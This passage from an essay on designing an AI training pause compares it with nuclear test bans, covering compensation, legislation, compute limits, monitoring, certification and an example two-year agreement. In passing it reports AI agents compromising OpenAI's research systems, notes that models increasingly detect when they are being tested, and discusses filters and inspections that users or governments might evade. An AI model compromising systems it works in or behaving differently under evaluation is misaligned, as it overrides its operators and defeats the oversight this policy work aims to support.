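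American payments would leave researchers in China free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project replies that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American methods. This might lengthen the six months but would not make a one-sided pause safe indefinitely. Unlike Russia in the 1990s, China can pay its own researchers, so stopping them would depend on an order from their government.

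### A law that needs no consent

Congress could also stop training without paying anyone. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Their published summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists a "corporate death penalty" for companies that break the law and up to 20 years in prison for individuals, but no compensation. Sanders said companies would bear any fall in their value under a separate bill to create a public AI wealth fund, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

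This approach avoids most of the problems of payment because it costs taxpayers little, rewards nobody for creating a risk and gives companies no reason to make threats. It also has a precedent, since Congress stopped American nuclear tests in 1992 before anyone had designed a programme to replace them.

The politics are harder now than in 1992. Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Nuclear tests in 1992 cost the government money and earned nothing, while a halt to AI training would hurt share prices and pension funds. Even a bill that is unlikely to pass may have some effect. Berkowitz suggests that company leaders called for limits in September partly to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The 1992 law had a similar effect on the weapons laboratories.

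A law would also face challenges in court. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, but American courts rarely treat a safety rule as a taking merely because it makes a business less valuable. The government would therefore probably not have to compensate shareholders for a ban on large training runs. A ban on research is more vulnerable because the First Amendment protects speech. Scher said it remains unclear whether the government may treat privately developed nuclear ideas as secret from the moment they are conceived, since the main case ended in a district court without settling the question.

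Payment would help with this legal problem. Weapons scientists accept secrecy and limits on publication as terms of their employment, so the government seldom has to impose those limits on them as private citizens. Hiring AI researchers on similar terms would let the government restrict much of their work by contract. Congress could then regulate mainly chips and training runs, which inspectors can check more easily than ideas.

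## What the safeguards would look like in an AI pause

Besides money, American presidents offered the weapons laboratories work that the bans still allowed, modern facilities, readiness to resume testing, better monitoring and, from 1995, yearly certification of the warheads. Writers on AI have proposed rules that resemble most of these promises, but rarely as a bargain with the people who would have to stop their work. The most detailed proposals are in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which covers permitted work, monitoring and review, but largely does the opposite of preserving readiness to resume.

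### Work that would stay legal

Scher and colleagues would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model. They would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Companies could keep adjusting their existing models, using up to 10²³ operations. Any run above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission, and exceptions could allow larger ones for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. They cite the 150-kiloton cap in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty as one precedent for a numerical limit.

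The draft treats research in much the same way. It encourages work on particular applications, such as drug discovery. It bans or closely monitors research into better general training methods, more efficient chips, and ways to spread one training run across many small sites.

The 1963 treaty let the laboratories continue their central activity, but these rules would end that of a leading AI company's research staff. The rules therefore resemble a comprehensive test ban with an exception for small experiments. The company could still sell its existing models, a large concession to its owners but a smaller one to researchers who want to build the next model.

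Permitted work could still make AI more capable, just as permitted underground tests improved warheads. The draft's definition of frontier methods excludes techniques that do not change the model itself, such as better ways of writing its instructions. Yet Scher and colleagues warn that a new technique of this kind could make an old model much better at a critical task. Companies would have a strong reason to put their best engineers on such techniques, because few other legal ways to improve their products would remain. They could also build software that lets a model use more tools, check its own work and run for longer. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) notes that running models for longer might make them dangerous without any new training. There is probably a limit to how much engineers can improve a fixed model's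 performance, but nobody knows where it is.

Safety research could have a similar effect. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make models follow people's intentions, and it helped turn those models into commercial chatbots. If a pause included funding for safety work, someone would have to decide which results companies could use in their products.

A limit on training would not last long without a limit on research into better methods too, because these methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. The estimates Barnett cites suggest that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Over two years the factor would be between 9 and 3,600, which would make any fixed limit on training nearly meaningless. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that a criminal ban would cut the effort going into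 such research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the guess speculative. If progress depends simply on total effort, two years at a tenth of the old effort would achieve what about ten weeks achieve now, reducing the computing power needed by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.3. The true figure could well be higher, since the people who carried on would choose the most promising ideas.

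### When the knowledge is in a file

The 1963 promise to maintain strong laboratories assumed that knowledge of weapons was held by people, who would leave if they had no interesting work. Much of what AI companies know is also in their models. A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, and Barnett puts the weights of the largest openly published models at about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Roger Batzel of Livermore feared that designers who stopped testing would lose their skills without noticing, but a stored model would work as well two years into a pause as on the first day.

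Models are also taking over some of the research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That figure is for unaided work in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at three quarters of the complex coding tasks for systems that run models.

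These figures do not mean that agents could do half of OpenAI's research. Researchers presumably hand over the tasks they think an agent can manage. Earlier in the year, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI also said that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue (Fortune, 2026).

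If a pause began now, there would therefore still be a reason to keep experienced researchers in legal work, since a secret project would need their judgement. But that reason is getting weaker because, as Scher points out, once AI can do most of the research, a secret project would need only chips.

The nearest equivalent of the 1963 promise would thus need rules for models as well as for staff. Scher suggests allowing AI chips to run only approved models, and using automated filters to detect when someone asks a model to do forbidden research. He notes that close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than close surveillance of people. But today's best models are already useful research assistants, so a pause that let companies keep selling them would put research assistants on the approved list. Preventing forbidden research would then depend mostly on the filters,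 and users might disguise their requests. Filters would also miss any copy running outside the monitored data centres, and Barnett says that a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train may need only a few to run.

### Readiness that nobody has to pay for

Readiness to resume AI training would mostly last without dedicated funding, whereas readiness to resume atmospheric tests declined once the government cut its budget. Data centres would stay busy serving customers, engineers would keep them running, and storing an unfinished model would cost almost nothing. A government would have to decide how much of this readiness to allow.

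OpenAI has provided a small example of a restart. On 20 July 2026 it shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems. Some training resumed under tighter security, but one kind of training on the latest models meant for release stayed paused for two weeks, Help Net Security reported. By mid-August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune. This suggests that a company that keeps its staff, chips and models can restart very quickly, though a partial halt of two weeks is weak evidence about restarting after a full halt of two years.

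After a longer pause, the restart could also be abrupt. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year during a two-year pause, companies would have four times as many chips when it ended. If forbidden research had also made training between 1.2 and 2.3 times more efficient, they could train models on the first day with the equivalent of five to nine times the old computing power. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's governing council cap yearly chip production, partly to prevent this kind of stockpiling.

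The main concern behind the proposed AI treaty is breakout time, meaning how long a country that abandoned the treaty would need to build superintelligence. A country could leave the 1963 test ban treaty with 90 days' notice and keep everything it needed for testing. A country leaving the AI treaty would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. These terms are nearly the opposite of the 1963 promise to stay ready to resume testing.

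The Joint Chiefs wanted to be ready to resume testing partly so that the Soviet Union would gain little by cheating. A similar threat to resume AI development would be less useful in an AI pause. Answering a Soviet nuclear test with an American one would not have put the United States in much greater danger, but Scher argued in his 2025 talk that a misaligned superintelligence would destroy its builder along with everyone else. A government that believed this would expect to make the disaster more likely by racing a rival that cheated. Its threat to race would be more convincing if it doubted Scher's argument, but then it would also be more tempted to leave the pause early.

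Scher and colleagues would instead deter cheating by threatening the cheater's chips, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military force. They mention possible switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres. Some readiness to resume might still help win consent, since the promise of a way back to testing mattered a great deal to Paul Robinson of Sandia in 1995. A government unsure whether AI is dangerous enough to need a pause would be more willing to stop if it knew it could start again.

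### Detecting a secret project

Most serious proposals for a pause include better monitoring. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can limit the development of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Scher and colleagues would require each country to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would then monitor the registered sites.

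Research is harder to monitor than large training runs. Scher lists 28 possible ways to monitor it and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best at finding secret projects. At known AI companies, he favours software that checks code for forbidden methods and calls in a human inspector only when necessary. But he cites a study of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the models' innovations with fewer than eight H100s. Under the draft treaty, that few chips would be legal to own and exempt from monitoring. The remaining protection is that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so a secret group would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas worked.

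The draft's inspection rules also have a gap. A country that suspected a hidden site could request a visit within 24 hours, but the whole governing council would have to agree. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory.

### Who would decide that it was safe to resume

Unlike the yearly certification of warheads, certifying an AI pause would involve judging separately whether everyone had obeyed it and whether it was safe to end.

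Inspectors could gather reasonable evidence about compliance. Scher and colleagues propose that the treaty's technical body test newly trained models, because an unexplained rise in ability might mean someone had found a better method. Scher suggests that at least five employees from different parts of each company regularly sign a statement that the company is doing no forbidden research. He cites as precedent an American law under which executives who sign false company accounts can face criminal charges.

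Safety would be much harder to certify. Scher says nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the ban only once safety researchers have spent years successfully solving such problems, experts agree that their methods work, and strong controls on misuse are in place. Their proposed treaty has no end date. A conference would review it every three years, but both the United States and China would have to agree to any change.

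Nearly everyone qualified to judge whether an AI pause should continue would have a stake in the decision. Company researchers who own shares would gain from an early end, while safety researchers whose salaries depended on the pause would gain from an extension. The country in the lead might want to continue the pause against its rivals' wishes. The laboratory directors who assess American warheads have a similar conflict of interest, since part of their laboratories' funding comes from a programme designed to make tests unnecessary.

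A government could reduce the problem by choosing judges with opposing interests and publishing any dissent. It could also guarantee safety researchers' funding for a year or two beyond the decision, so that they would not lose their jobs by recommending an end to the pause. These measures would make a biased majority easier to notice, though they would not make the judges neutral.

What happens if no one makes a decision may matter more than who the judges are. The American testing moratorium of 1992 began as a nine-month halt and has never ended. An AI pause that continued until someone voted to end it might last just as long, especially if it was popular. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. A pause that ended unless someone renewed it would give companies a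 date to prepare for and a reason to lobby against renewal.

### A two-year pause with five terms

The following example supposes that the United States and China agree to pause for two years. It combines published proposals with invented terms.

| | Rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Companies may run existing models. New training stops at 10²⁴ operations and adjustments to old models at 10²³. Companies must report any software that makes an old model much more capable. | Limits from Scher and colleagues; reporting rule invented |
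| Retained expertise | Governments fund posts for researchers to study existing models. AI agents run only in monitored data centres, where filters look for forbidden research. | Filters from Scher; the rest invented |
| Readiness | Companies keep their staff, data centres and unfinished models. Factories make only enough AI chips to replace old ones. After the pause, the training limit rises tenfold every six months. | Production cap adapted from Scher and colleagues; the rest invented |
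| Monitoring | Each country registers all groups of chips above 16 H100s. It must admit inspectors to up to 20 suspected sites a year and cannot veto a visit. | Register and number of visits from Scher and colleagues; loss of veto invented |
| Certification and exit | After 12 and 21 months, a panel of company scientists, independent safety researchers and outsiders reports on obedience and safety. The pause ends after 24 months unless both governments extend it. | Invented |

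The fixed end date makes this pause easier to accept than the draft treaty, much as President Carter's three-year test ban was easier for the laboratories to accept than a permanent one. The pause has the same weakness as Carter's ban, since companies would spend the second year preparing to resume. To make that preparation less worthwhile, the training limit would rise gradually. A model needing 10²⁷ operations would not become legal until 18 months after the pause ended.

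The terms on readiness and monitoring conflict. Suppose that a company has an unfinished model that needs 10²⁷ operations in total, and that training is three quarters complete when the pause begins. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, larger groups of chips would need the following times:

| | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
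| Train the model from the beginning | About 3 years | About 4 months |
| Finish the last quarter | About 10 months | About 1 month |

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with around 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000. A secret site with 10,000 chips would therefore be near the limit of what a government could hide. It could not train the model from the beginning within two years unless secret research made training at least 1.6 times more efficient. If it had a copy of the unfinished model, it could finish training with more than a year to spare. The agreement would therefore make the inspectors' task much harder by letting companies keep unfinished models.

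Readiness and monitoring did not conflict in this way after 1963, because the American aircraft and crews waiting to resume atmospheric tests did not help a Soviet official planning a secret one. An unfinished AI model, however, would be useful to anyone who stole it and to a government that secretly moved its own company's copy to a hidden site.

The two governments could resolve much of the conflict by requiring companies to delete their unfinished models but letting them keep their staff and data centres. A company with 100,000 chips would then need four months instead of one to produce the model after the limits were lifted. A secret project with 10,000 chips would need three years instead of ten months. Deletion would delay an honest company by about three months and a secret project by more than two years.

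Nobody knows how to prove that a company has deleted a model. Barnett explains that ordinary training already leaves many copies on different chips, and that a developer could take one more easily than an outside thief. Deletion would still reduce the number of copies available to steal, but each government would have to accept some risk that the other had kept one. The risk would be smaller if the pause began before companies started their next large training runs. Otherwise, the company closest to finishing a model would lose the most by deleting it and have the strongest reason to keep a copy.
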